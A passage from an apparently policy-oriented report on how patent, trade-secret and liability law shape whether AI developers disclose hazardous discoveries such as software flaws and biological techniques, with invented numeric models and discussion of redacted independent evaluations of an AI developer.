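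Some invented figures show how much depends on the inventorship rule. Suppose the exclusive right to Find B would be worth V = $10 million if it held up in court, and that the chance of this is q. Silence is worth $4 million to the developer, as before, all of it from what it keeps secret. A patent would reveal the technique but not the search method, leaving secrets worth $1 million. Leaving aside publicity, damages and sanctions, the developer gains by patenting if

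1 + 10q > 4

that is, if q is above 30%. A developer with good evidence of a human inventor, say q = 80%, expects $9 million and files. With q = 20% it expects only $3 million and stays silent. So the human inventor rule can keep a dangerous technique out of print, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

The reward is therefore smallest for Find A, whose disclosure would benefit society most, and largest for Find B, which is dangerous to publish.

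### Whether refusing patents leads to secrecy

Goldstein and Holman argue that the current rule will produce invalid patents, more reliance on trade secrecy and less disclosure. They reason that a company that cannot stop others from copying a published discovery will prefer not to publish it. The law firm Nixon Peabody already advises clients to consider trade secrecy where no human inventor is clear. Tomašev and colleagues add that without some exclusive right, fewer companies would pay for expensive testing such as clinical trials, and more ideas would go unexplored. These are predictions and advice rather than measurements. Goldstein and Holman give examples of AI doing inventive work, but none of a company keeping a discovery secret because it could not get a patent. Evidence on that point has to come from research on how companies choose between patents and secrecy.

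One reply to the worry about secrecy is that refusing patents enlarges the public domain, but this is true only of discoveries that become public. Using a discovery sometimes reveals it. Chemists can analyse a new drug once it is on sale, and anyone can read a repair to an open-source library once its maintainers install it. Someone with an attack on encryption, however, could use it for years without the victims noticing, so the worry about secrecy is strongest for discoveries of that sort.

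Companies can also name a human who did enough to count as the inventor, or who appears to have done enough. King warns that organisations may credit employees with discoveries that machines largely made. Such claims would often be hard to disprove. Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that when a person and an AI agent keep responding to each other, nobody may be able to separate their contributions afterwards. The human inventor rule is therefore weaker in practice than on paper, but naming a human is still risky, because inventors must sign an oath and the patent may fail just when it becomes valuable.

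Another objection is that patents may not be needed. Rai observes in *The Reliability Response* that if AI made innovation much cheaper relative to copying, it would undermine the basic incentive case for intellectual property. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 to find, and Anthropic gave it away. A company hardly needs a 20-year monopoly to recover that sum, though it may well need one to pay for a drug trial.

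AI may also make valid patents less valuable. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) discusses "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related ones. If they can design around the original claims within weeks, the patent's value, V, falls, and even a developer that can name a human inventor may keep the discovery secret.

The rule that AI systems cannot be inventors is probably a minor cause of secrecy about hazardous discoveries. A patent on an attack on a cipher or a flaw in a software library would earn little even without the rule. The rule matters more in biology, where patent licences can be worth a lot of money.

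### Defensive publication

A company can also publish a discovery to stop rivals from patenting it, which lawyers call defensive publication. This works because a patent requires something new, and anything already available to the public is not new. Defensive publication needs no human inventor, so it suits discoveries made by AI. If a developer publishes what its system found, a rival that later finds the same thing cannot patent it by naming an employee as inventor.

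Unfortunately, a defensive publication can block a later patent on its own only if it gives a skilled reader enough detail to make the invention. A vaguer publication may help to show that the invention was obvious, but its protection is less certain. An announcement without the method, such as the one Anthropic and OpenAI made in December, would therefore be poor protection against a rival's patent. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger would give no protection because they reveal nothing about a finding.

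Developers will probably rarely publish hazards for this reason. For Find A, releasing the patch makes the repair public anyway, and no one is trying to patent the flaw. For Find B, a developer might reasonably fear that a rival will patent the technique and demand royalties. But US law gives some protection to a company that began using an invention commercially at least a year before the rival filed, and a developer that doesn't plan to use the technique doesn't need that protection.

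AI could also make defensive publications unreliable by producing them in bulk. *How Will AI Affect Patent Disclosures?* warns that patent offices may wrongly refuse patents because of earlier AI-generated documents that do not disclose the inventions. A company could publish large numbers of plausible technical descriptions to try to block its competitors' patents. Some of those descriptions might be both correct and dangerous, and the company might have published them without checking.

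### Proposals for new rights

Goldstein and Holman want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. They would replace "individual" in the statute with "inventive entity" and remove the oath requirement. Patents could then no longer be invalidated because an AI conceived the invention, so developers would have less reason to hide what their systems did.

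Tomašev and colleagues discuss the smaller change of widening human inventorship to include people who set the problem and its constraints, give feedback and steer the AI system. They also mention proposals for a new kind of right in AI-generated research. They suggest a digital token that binds its buyer to a confidentiality agreement, so that a laboratory could pay to use a secret discovery without its owner publishing it. For a hazardous discovery, this would avoid the patent system's requirement to disclose it publicly, but buyers would need to be vetted.

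The proposals to widen patents would apply to dangerous discoveries in the same way as to any others. In the example above, a rule that let owners file without inventors could raise q from 20% to 80%, and the developer would then publish Find B instead of keeping it secret. To get the benefits for medicine without this effect, lawmakers would have to combine the new right with some check on what the patent office publishes.

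The USPTO could change its guidance without new legislation, and IPWatchdog notes that the next administration might do so. Only Congress or the courts could change the rule that an inventor must be human.

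## Trade secrets and the economics of keeping a discovery quiet

A developer that cannot patent a discovery, or does not want to, can keep it as a trade secret. It files nothing and pays no fee. Because it does not have to name an inventor, even a discovery that an AI system made alone can qualify. Protection starts at once and lasts until the information gets out.

### The legal test

Two overlapping laws protect trade secrets in the United States. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model text that a national body of state law commissioners published in 1979, and nearly every state has adopted it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a federal claim for secrets connected with interstate or foreign commerce. Under both, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

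1. It has "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it.
2. Those people could not readily work it out by proper means.
3. Its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

To win a lawsuit, the owner must also show misappropriation, which roughly means that somebody got the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or used or revealed it in breach of a duty of confidence. Friedman, Landes and Posner's *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (1991) explains that the owner has no remedy if the secret leaks by accident or a competitor uncovers it by reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). Independent discovery is also lawful, so a rival whose own model finds the same flaw has not misappropriated the secret.

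Neither Act stops a developer from publishing its own secret at any time, though publishing permanently ends the protection. But an employee, contractor or outside evaluator who reveals the secret can face a lawsuit, unless an immunity for certain whistleblowers applies. The developer can therefore decide whether to disclose a hazard on behalf of nearly everyone who learned of it through their work for the developer.

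European law is similar. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive follows the test in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets* (Searle, 2021) summarises this test as requiring that the information be secret, be reasonably protected and derive value from its secrecy. The directive's preamble defines commercial value broadly enough to include information whose loss would harm its holder's scientific and technical potential. That makes it a little easier in Europe to protect a finding that nobody would buy.

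### Which parts of a discovery qualify

The finding, the method and the model's capability give different answers under the test.

| Information | Value from secrecy | Can others properly work it out? | Likely status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find A, the software flaw | Small, unless the developer would sell it | Yes, by a search that gets cheaper each year | Doubtful |
| Find B, the biological technique | Possibly large, if it helps to make medicines | Only with laboratory work | Probably a trade secret |
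| The method of search | Large, because the developer can use it again | With difficulty, since the result may show little of it | Clearly a trade secret, if guarded |
| The fact that a model can make such finds | Some, before release | Easily, once customers can test the model | A trade secret only until release or announcement |

It is doubtful whether Find A meets the first condition. Some brokers and governments buy unpublished flaws, so a flaw can have a market price even if its finder would never sell it. A developer claiming protection can also rely on the words "actual or potential". But a court may be reluctant to count what criminals would pay toward a flaw's value.

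The second condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. The official comment on the Uniform Act treats information as readily ascertainable if it is in trade journals, reference books or other published materials. It also says that someone who spends a lot of time and money on reverse engineering can hold the result as a trade secret. The attack on HAWK took days of expensive computing to find, so it would have qualified by that standard while it was secret. If next year's models can find such attacks in minutes, a finding may stop being a trade secret even though nobody has published it.

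The method is the easiest to protect as a trade secret. Both Acts cover methods, techniques, processes and programs, and a good way to search for flaws keeps its value after the first flaw is repaired. Anthropic gave up protection for the prompts it published with its July attacks, but publishing one set of prompts does not expose a company's other tools. A developer can also advertise its model's ability to find flaws and still protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

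A developer can disclose a discovery privately without losing trade secret protection if the recipient signs a confidentiality agreement, because the developer has then taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The volunteers who maintain open-source software seldom sign such agreements, so reporting a flaw to them may forfeit protection for it, though the developer usually loses little as a result.

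Officials who leak trade secrets submitted to the US government commit an offence, and the freedom of information law exempts such material. The Constitution also limits disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses them. It owes nothing if the law made clear, before the company submitted the data, that officials might disclose them. A law requiring developers to report hazards would be less likely to create a duty to compensate them if it specified from the start what officials could publish.

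### How a secret method can hold back a warning

The parts of a discovery with the most commercial value may not be the parts that defenders need. Software maintainers need to know where a flaw is, but they don't need the prompts that found it, which may be worth millions to the AI developer. Protecting the method conflicts with warning defenders when the developer cannot give a convincing warning, or any warning, without revealing it.

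In the earlier figures for Find A, silence scored higher because it preserved secrets worth $4 million, while a report to the maintainers preserved only $1 million. Suppose the flaw itself was worth almost nothing and the $3 million difference was the value of the method, which a full report would expose. If the developer could write a report that kept $2 million of secrets safe, reporting privately would score $3.5 million against $3 million for silence. The developer would then warn the maintainers, even though neither the flaw nor the law had changed.

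A developer can usually prove that a single software flaw exists by sharing a file that crashes the program, which reveals little about how the flaw was found. A batch of 500 similar flaws reveals more, because a rival can see what kind of code the system searches well. A warning based on a trend is even harder to support without revealing trade secrets, since the evidence may consist of the developer's internal measurements.

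A developer can sometimes use a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its quantum circuits, to show that a claim is true without revealing the discovery behind it. Many biological claims can't be proved this way, because a sceptic would want to repeat the experiment. The developer can instead show its evidence to a trusted outsider under a confidentiality agreement, and trade secret law makes such an agreement easier to enforce.

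### Why the law protects secrets

Friedman and colleagues defended trade secret law, which helps companies conceal knowledge, by arguing that it fills gaps left by patents. An inventor may prefer secrecy because a patent is too expensive for a modest invention, because patent law excludes the invention, or because they expect to profit from it for longer than a patent lasts. The law also allows reverse engineering, which is useful because someone who takes a competitor's product apart often learns how to improve on it. Besen and Raskind (1991) liked much of this approach but were less confident that the law was efficient, and wanted more empirical evidence.

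This theory fits the search method better than the hazard it uncovers. Trade secret law does not forbid someone else from independently making the same discovery. Society may get a cheaper or better drug when a competitor finds the same drug, but it gains nothing when a criminal finds the same flaw.

Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, goes further and argues that trade secret law encourages disclosure. Without it, companies would spend too much on physical barriers and restrictive contracts, and would share ideas with fewer people. An inventor can show an idea to a possible buyer because the law lets the inventor sue if the buyer steals it. Lemley argues that the secrecy requirement reserves trade secret law for information that its owner could hide. Anyone who sees a paper clip can tell how it works, so its inventor can protect it only with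 a patent.

Lemley's argument is about sharing with employees, partners and customers. Managed access requires roughly this kind of limited sharing, so the argument has some force for hazardous discoveries. A developer is more willing to let a panel of cryptographers examine an attack if the panel's members can be sued for misusing the attack. But the argument gives no reason to expect developers to publish.

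Trade secret law lets a company rely on courts and spend less on physical security, which is a benefit when the secret is an ordinary one. But the threat of a lawsuit does not deter foreign intelligence services or criminals, and if they steal a hazardous discovery, damages paid to the developer do not help the people they attack. A developer that guards a dangerous finding only as well as its commercial value justifies may therefore guard it too lightly.

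James Anton and Dennis Yao's *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004) models how much of an invention a company reveals. The company has found a cheaper way to make something, and its rival does not know how much cheaper. Revealing part of the technique shows the rival that the company is a strong competitor, which makes the rival less aggressive, but it also gives the rival something to copy. If patents offer weak protection, the company patents and reveals its small improvements and keeps most details of its large ones secret.

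By announcing a discovery without the method, a developer similarly shows customers and rivals that it has a powerful AI model while withholding what they would need to catch up. But the economic model leaves out attackers, who also learn from a partial disclosure. Its main prediction is disputed even for ordinary inventions. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, note that theorists disagree about whether companies patent their most valuable inventions, and that most empirical studies find companies are more likely to patent these.

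Ganglmair and Reimers put the emphasis on visibility, meaning how easily an outsider can see an invention at work. Call it φ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A patent is worth more if φ is high, because the owner can catch people who copy the invention. Secrecy is worth more if φ is low. Let v be the invention's commercial value, λ the extra benefit a patent brings, and τ the chance that the law protects a secret. In the simplest version of their model, a patent is worth φ(1 + λ)v and secrecy is worth τ(1 − φ)v. The inventor therefore patents if

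φ ≥ τ / (1 + λ + τ)

The commercial value v cancels out. If λ is 0.1, as they assume in their simulations, and τ is 0.5, inventors patent everything with a visibility above 0.31. Raising τ to 0.9 raises that threshold to 0.45, so inventors keep inventions between the two values secret instead of patenting them. An AI search method that leaves no trace in its results has a visibility near zero, so its owner would keep it secret at either value of τ. Changes in trade secret law matter most for inventions near the threshold.

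### What secrecy is worth

A simple model shows how the value of a secret depends on the rediscovery rate. It is illustrative, and all the dollar amounts are invented. Suppose a secret earns a profit of P dollars a year until somebody else finds the same thing, after which it earns nothing. Let d be the discount rate, which makes future money worth less than money today, and r the rediscovery rate. After t years the secret survives with probability e^(−rt), and a dollar earned then is worth e^(−dt) today. Adding up the profits over all future years gives

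S = P / (d + r)

Here r is the average number of independent finds a year, so it can exceed 1. The earlier estimate of how long the December weaknesses could stay secret used the chance of at least one find in a year, and a 50% chance is equivalent to a rate of about 0.69. The table assumes a profit of $10 million a year and a discount rate of 10%.

| Finds per year, r | Average wait | Chance of a find within a year | S |
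| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No rediscovery | 0% | $100 million |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 10% | $50 million |
| 0.69 | 17 months | 50% | $12.6 million |
| 2 | 6 months | 86% | $4.8 million |
| 4 | 3 months | 98% | $2.4 million |

The discount rate hardly matters once rediscovery is fast. What matters is the annual profit and how many months the lead lasts.

The model makes two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the rate of rediscovery stays constant. A rival's chance of finding an attack may be close to zero until its AI model reaches a certain level, and then jump. This changes the result only slightly, because a guaranteed lead of six months would be worth $4.9 million, almost the same as one that averages six months. The second assumption is that rediscovery ends the profit. If the second finder also keeps quiet, the first may go on earning without knowing about the rediscovery, so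 the formula can undervalue secrets in an industry where every firm is secretive.

Rival laboratories sometimes make the same discovery at nearly the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI may have done with the December weaknesses. Their systems are trained on much of the same published research, and both companies have reason to test famous algorithms. Rediscovery is probably faster for a widely used cipher than for an obscure library, so the secrets attackers most want may stay secret for the shortest time.

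A single coincidence, however, gives only a rough estimate of how often a weakness will be found. If two laboratories found the same weakness exactly three months apart, the obvious estimate would be four finds a year. But if waiting times are random in the way the model assumes, a standard 95% confidence interval from that single gap runs from about 0.1 to 15 finds a year, and S could be anything from $50 million to less than $0.7 million. Selection also distorts the estimate. Outsiders hear about coincidences when both finders come forward, but never hear about discoveries that only one company made and kept to itself, or pairs in which the second finder stayed silent. Researchers have measured rediscovery for some software flaws, but too little is public about the December weaknesses to do the same.

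If r is high, a secret loses most of its commercial value and does not protect the public for long. Both are reasons to warn defenders early, though a developer may still stay silent.

### Why a company may keep a secret that is worth little

In the model, leaving aside damages and sanctions, a developer gains from each further week of silence as long as S exceeds R, the value of the publicity it would get by disclosing. With two finds a year, S is $4.8 million, so a developer that expected $5 million worth of publicity would publish at once, for fear that a rival would get the credit. Most flaws bring no such reward. If R is zero, even a secret worth $50,000 is worth keeping, and reporting a flaw also takes staff time.

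A short lead can also be worth a lot. If a search method earns $100 million a year, two rediscoveries a year still leave S at almost $48 million. Rivals may also rediscover the method less often than the finding, since they can find the same flaw by a different route. A developer that worries about exposing its method may therefore stay silent about a flaw that much of the industry is about to find.

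A company that suspects others have made the same discovery may leave the reporting to them. A rival will bear the expense of the report, users will get their patch, and the silent company will reveal nothing about its own progress. If every company reasons this way, nobody warns the maintainers. But a company with the same suspicion may report the discovery if it could win credit for doing so, or if its executives fear being asked, after a rival's report, what they knew and when.

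Keeping a finding quiet also lets the developer publish it later, whereas publication cannot be undone. That is a good reason to delay publishing any dangerous finding for a short time, but a poor reason to withhold Find A indefinitely, because every month of waiting leaves the library's users exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

### Evidence from patent records

Economists cannot count trade secrets directly, so they study patents instead. If companies apply for fewer patents after the law strengthens trade secret protection, they are probably keeping secret some inventions they would otherwise have patented.

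Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, used the fact that states adopted the Uniform Act in different years. He scored each state's protection from 0 to 1, based on six features of its law such as the time limit for suing and the size of punitive damages. He followed the patent applications of 793 listed companies from 1984 to 1999, and gave each company the average score of the states where it had research facilities.

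States might have strengthened their trade secrets laws for reasons connected with patenting. To account for this, Png used the timing of three other uniform laws, all unrelated to invention, to predict when states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Those laws covered the legal definition of death, federal liens and fraudulent transfers of property.

The average increase in a company's trade secret protection was associated with 38.6% fewer patent applications a year later. Many companies in the sample did research in several states, so this figure does not measure what happened when a single state adopted the Act. The estimate is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.045, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimated fall shrank to 25% after three years and 6% after five, and the later figures were not significant. Png's explanation is that companies quickly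 keep more of their existing inventions secret, then gradually bring more products to market and patent some of them.

The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the analysis accounts for the three other laws. Without them, Png found a fall of only 6.9%, which was not statistically significant. He gives good reasons to prefer the larger figure but acknowledges that it may describe only particular places. The larger figure depends more on companies with laboratories in Illinois, where two of the other laws came in around the same time as the trade secrets Act, and less on those with laboratories in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

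He also found that patent applications fell by 70% among companies in states that weakly enforced agreements not to work for a competitor, and by a negligible 1% among the rest. California refuses to enforce most such agreements, which suggests that the effect could be strong there. Companies that spent heavily on research also reacted more than others.

Drug companies, by contrast, filed about 25% more patents. Png suggests that secrecy is a poor substitute for a drug patent because chemists can easily analyse the drug, but that stronger protection for secrets still encouraged companies to bring more drugs to market. Stronger trade secret law might therefore not keep a hazardous biological technique out of print if a product on sale reveals it.

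Ganglmair and Reimers studied which inventions disappear from the patent record, using 1.45 million US patents filed between 1976 and 2008. They separated patents that covered a process, such as a way of making something, from those that covered only products. Outsiders usually find it harder to see a process than a product. When a state adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the chance that a patent covered a process fell by 1.5% to 2.2% of its earlier level.

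That is a small change in the mix, but the patent counts are consistent with it. A one-point rise in the protection score was associated with 11% to 16% fewer process patents and no significant change in product patents. The typical rise was about a third of a point, so adoption would have removed perhaps one process patent in twenty. As a check, Ganglmair and Reimers randomly assigned adoption dates to states 1,000 times, and only three of those trials produced a larger fall than the real dates. They regard their estimates as lower bounds because stronger protection may also have led companies to invent more processes.

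Both studies found that patenting fell, but by very different amounts. Ganglmair and Reimers found that a full-point rise in protection cut all patenting by at most 10%, whereas Png found a fall of 38.6% from a rise of only a fifth of a point. Png's figure without the other laws is closer to theirs, and they report that their own results get stronger when they use his technique, so we can't dismiss either figure. Companies do seem to patent less when secrets are better protected, especially when outsiders cannot see the invention, but it does not seem safe to apply the 38.6% figure to anything else.

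### What patents can reveal about hazards

These studies apply most directly to the developer's search method, which is more likely to be kept secret because it is a process, is hard to see from outside, and belongs to companies that do a lot of research. The studies are much less informative about findings. Nobody was going to patent Find A, so keeping it secret would not change the patent record.

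A missing patent is also ambiguous, because the company may have kept the invention secret, published it in a journal, or never made it. People at manufacturing companies made most of the inventions in these studies, decades before AI could search for thousands of flaws. The studies measure commercial value or visibility, and none measures danger. Searle's review for the British government calls the evidence on trade secrets generally weak, partly because companies that keep secrets are reluctant to answer questions about them.

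In Ganglmair and Reimers's simulation, stronger protection for secrets can benefit society when research is expensive, because companies would otherwise do less of it. When research is cheap, protection mainly stops others from building on what a company has found. AI has made some research very cheap, which suggests that society gets less in return for protecting its results. But they counted everything built on a discovery as a benefit. Some of what others build on a dangerous technique will be weapons, so the conclusion holds for Find A but not Find B.

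### When commercial and safety reasons overlap

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen more of a developer's secrets than most outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the material and publish their conclusions.

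METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The news agency AP (2026) summarised the main finding as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR disclosed that they did. It could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

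According to METR, Anthropic said the missing material was confidential and could have helped rival developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, since a competitor that learned Anthropic's techniques would catch up. It is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast or that the next developer to learn the techniques will be less careful. Readers therefore can't tell from the explanation which motive was stronger.

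Anthropic's willingness to show METR the evidence also does not establish whether safety or competition motivated its secrecy. A company worried only about safety would show the evidence to a trusted evaluator, and a company worried only about competitors would do the same if the evaluator was bound to confidentiality. The company's treatment of information that only one of these motives would lead it to withhold, such as a technique that would help rivals but endanger nobody, would be better evidence. Outsiders rarely see how companies handle such information.

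Earlier reviews by METR involved fewer important redactions. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage using a version with five passages that the public one lacked. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, and the redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. Anthropic may have become more secretive by November. But the November assessment dealt with research methods and speed, which are a developer's most valuable secrets, so Anthropic would have removed more even if its policy had not changed.

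Secrecy also made it hard to verify what caused an earlier jump in capability. According to a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the jump to human researchers, but said its most direct evidence was the hardest to substantiate publicly because the details were "research-sensitive". The most convincing evidence of how a model improved will often reveal how to improve other models.

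A public summary can also omit useful information without stating anything false. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just below 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But they thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version alone had less reason to suspect.

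This evidence concerned the company's methods and capabilities and was not itself a hazardous discovery. The warning did reach the public. Lemley's theory fits this case fairly well, since a confidential arrangement let outsiders see far more than Anthropic would have published. But nobody else could check METR's reasoning. That matters because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

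*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that courts and regulators should not accept trade secrecy claims at face value when companies use algorithms to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. These companies act partly on the public's behalf but have interests of their own. They can disclose information in stages or to different audiences, and signs of a problem can shift the burden to the company to justify its secrecy. For example, a lender can publish its error rates without helping competitors much, and high error rates would then justify a closer look.

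Hazardous discoveries have no comparable statistic, and attackers as well as competitors could use what is disclosed. But the method and the finding can still be judged separately. A developer that withholds both should be able to explain to a regulator why a warning about the finding alone would expose the method, or why the finding is too dangerous to share even with the people who could fix the problem.

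## How liability affects the search for hazards and the duty to warn

In a lawsuit over an accident, much depends on what the defendant knew. Jurors tend to be harder on a company that studied a danger and did nothing than on one that never looked. The threat of damages gives a developer a reason to fix the hazards it knows about, but it can also give it a reason not to look for others.

### What a company knew and what it should have known

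A victim who sues for negligence in the United States must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what the defendant could foresee. Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. If a precaution costs B and would prevent a loss L that has probability P, a company that skips the precaution is negligent when

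B < P × L

A company that has measured the probability of harm can't easily tell a jury that it thought the risk was tiny. It can try this argument if it never measured the probability, but ignorance is only a partial defence. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey apply similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 primer for RAND, a research institute, warning that developers may substantially increase their exposure to liability if they skip the rigorous testing that leading companies do.

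Still, it is harder to prove what a company should have discovered than what it did discover. The victim has to show which test a careful company would have run and what that test would have revealed. For a flaw that only an unreleased AI model could find, this may be impossible.

The maker of a product must also warn buyers of foreseeable risks if a reasonable warning would reduce them. In many states this duty can also arise after the sale. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, would require a later warning when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, the people in danger probably don't know of it, the seller can identify and reach them, and the danger is serious enough to justify the expense. A developer that sells access to a model online has a list of its customers and can write to them the same day, so it could hardly argue that a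 warning was impractical. But it is unsettled in American law whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI.

Before a trial, plaintiffs can demand relevant internal documents. For an AI developer, these could include test results, staff emails and logs of what its models did. A judge can order the plaintiff's lawyers to keep trade secrets confidential, but they can still use the documents in the case. If the company deliberately deletes the files, the judge may tell the jury to assume that they were damaging. Federal rules stop a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, but they don't give the same protection to tests that the company ran before the accident.

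*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which nondisclosure was an issue. Knowing about a hazard can also expose a company to punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. California allows them when a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety, which requires knowing about the danger. In a 1981 case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire, a California appeals court upheld punitive damages of $3.5 million, reduced from the jury's award of $125 million. It did so partly because Ford's own crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel tank and a repair would have been cheap.

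### Hazards in other people's systems and in nature

All of this concerns harm from the defendant's own products or conduct. American law generally imposes no duty to warn strangers of a danger that the defendant did not create. Someone who notices that a neighbour's brakes are failing, for example, may lawfully say nothing. A developer whose AI system discovers Find A is in much the same position, because somebody else maintains the flawed library and the developer neither wrote nor sells it.

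There are exceptions, including one for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A developer has no comparable relationship with the unknown users of a software library, though it may have one with a customer whose code it was hired to check. A developer that promises to warn the library's maintainers, and so leads others not to warn them, may also have to take reasonable care to do so.

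The exception for people who create a new risk should most worry a developer who stays silent. Finding a flaw doesn't create a new risk, but carelessly storing a working attack might. The NSA kept an attack on Windows called EternalBlue until outsiders obtained and published it in 2017. Others then built it into WannaCry, a program that disabled computers in British hospitals. A private company that lost such an attack would not have a government's immunity from lawsuits.

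Even then, most victims would recover little. American negligence law usually doesn't compensate strangers for purely financial losses, the kind most attacks on software cause. The earlier figures for Find A included expected damages of $1 million from silence and $0.5 million from a private report. If both are close to zero, silence scores $4 million and reporting scores $3 million, which doubles silence's lead. Current liability law therefore gives a developer very little reason to report Find A.

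However, the line between a developer's own product and other people's products is less clear for AI than for most industries. If a developer's model discovers Find A in an afternoon, customers using the same model can discover it too, so the discovery is also a test result that shows what the developer's own product can do. American courts often refuse to hold a company responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, but they are less likely to refuse if the company could foresee the crime. A record of thousands of flaws found by a model would be good evidence that its developer could foresee attackers using it in the same way.

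Find B, the biological technique, is a fact about nature. No manufacturer is responsible for it, and a developer that keeps quiet about it does not breach any general duty to warn. Publishing the technique raises separate liability questions. But the developer's model is still a product or service, and if it gives a customer instructions for the technique, the victims could argue that the developer should have tested for this and blocked it.

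### Whether a developer should run the test

An invented example shows how these rules affect whether a developer looks for hazards. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its product contains a hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $1 million and will reveal the hazard if it is there. A fix, if one exists, costs $5 million and reduces the harm to $10 million.

Under negligence, suppose a court would hold the developer liable with a probability of 20% if it was ignorant of the hazard or applied the fix, and 80% if it knew and did nothing. In millions of dollars, its expected costs are:

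- Never test: 0.1 × 100 × 0.2 = 2
- Test, and fix any hazard: 1 + 0.1 × (5 + 10 × 0.2) = 1.7
- Test, but no fix exists: 1 + 0.1 × 100 × 0.8 = 9

Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm, whatever it knew.

| Choice | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never test | $2 million | $10 million |
| Test and fix | $1.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Test, but no fix exists | $9 million | $11 million |

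The strict liability figures are also the costs to society, since they include all harm and prevention costs. Society saves $7.5 million if the developer tests and fixes the hazard, but under negligence the developer saves only $0.3 million. If the test cost $1.4 million, it would no longer be worthwhile for the developer, even though it would still save society much more than it cost.

The developer usually won't know in advance whether a fix exists. Let f be the chance that it does. Under negligence, testing pays if

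1.7f + 9(1 − f) < 2

which means that f must be above 96%. Under strict liability, f only has to be above 12%, the same as for society. For any value in between, a developer that faces negligence would rather not know, even though the test is worth running.

The gap depends heavily on the assumption that ignorant developers are fairly unlikely to be held liable. Under Hand's formula, a developer that could expect to find a fix should be held liable for not testing, because testing and fixing cost $1.5 million on average and prevent $9 million of expected harm. If courts applied the formula reliably and also held ignorant developers liable 80% of the time, the threshold for f would fall from 96% to 14%. If courts instead treated a developer that knew of a hazard but had no way to fix it as leniently as an ignorant one, the threshold would fall only to 77%, because the developer would still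 have to pay for the test.

The 80% figure may also be too high for a hazard that nobody can fix, because the developer has no repair to neglect. But a developer can nearly always do something, such as withdrawing the product or warning people, and a jury might expect it to.

Find A has a fix. If the developer uses the library in its own products, the second row of the table applies, and the developer has a weak incentive to look for the flaw. If only other people use the library, the developer escapes most of the costs in the table whether it looks or not, so any incentive to search has to come from elsewhere, such as publicity or customers who pay for security.

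The table's last row applies to Find B, and a developer facing negligence liability has a strong reason not to search. Society may be better off if developers leave some areas of biology alone, because a biological technique does no harm until somebody thinks of it. A software flaw, by contrast, exists before anyone finds it, so searching gives defenders a chance to fix it. The developer should still find out whether its model can help customers with dangerous biology that is already known, because customers will find out if the developer doesn't. In that case, safeguards on the model may work as a fix, even though the technique itself has none.

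### What economists have concluded about testing

The argument for strict liability comes from a standard result in the economics of accidents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a company that can spend 3 on precautions to cut expected losses from 15 to 10, or 6 to cut them to 8. Spending 3 gives the lowest total cost, 13. Under strict liability, the company has to pay for all the losses, so it will choose to spend 3 without a court having to work out what reasonable care would have been.

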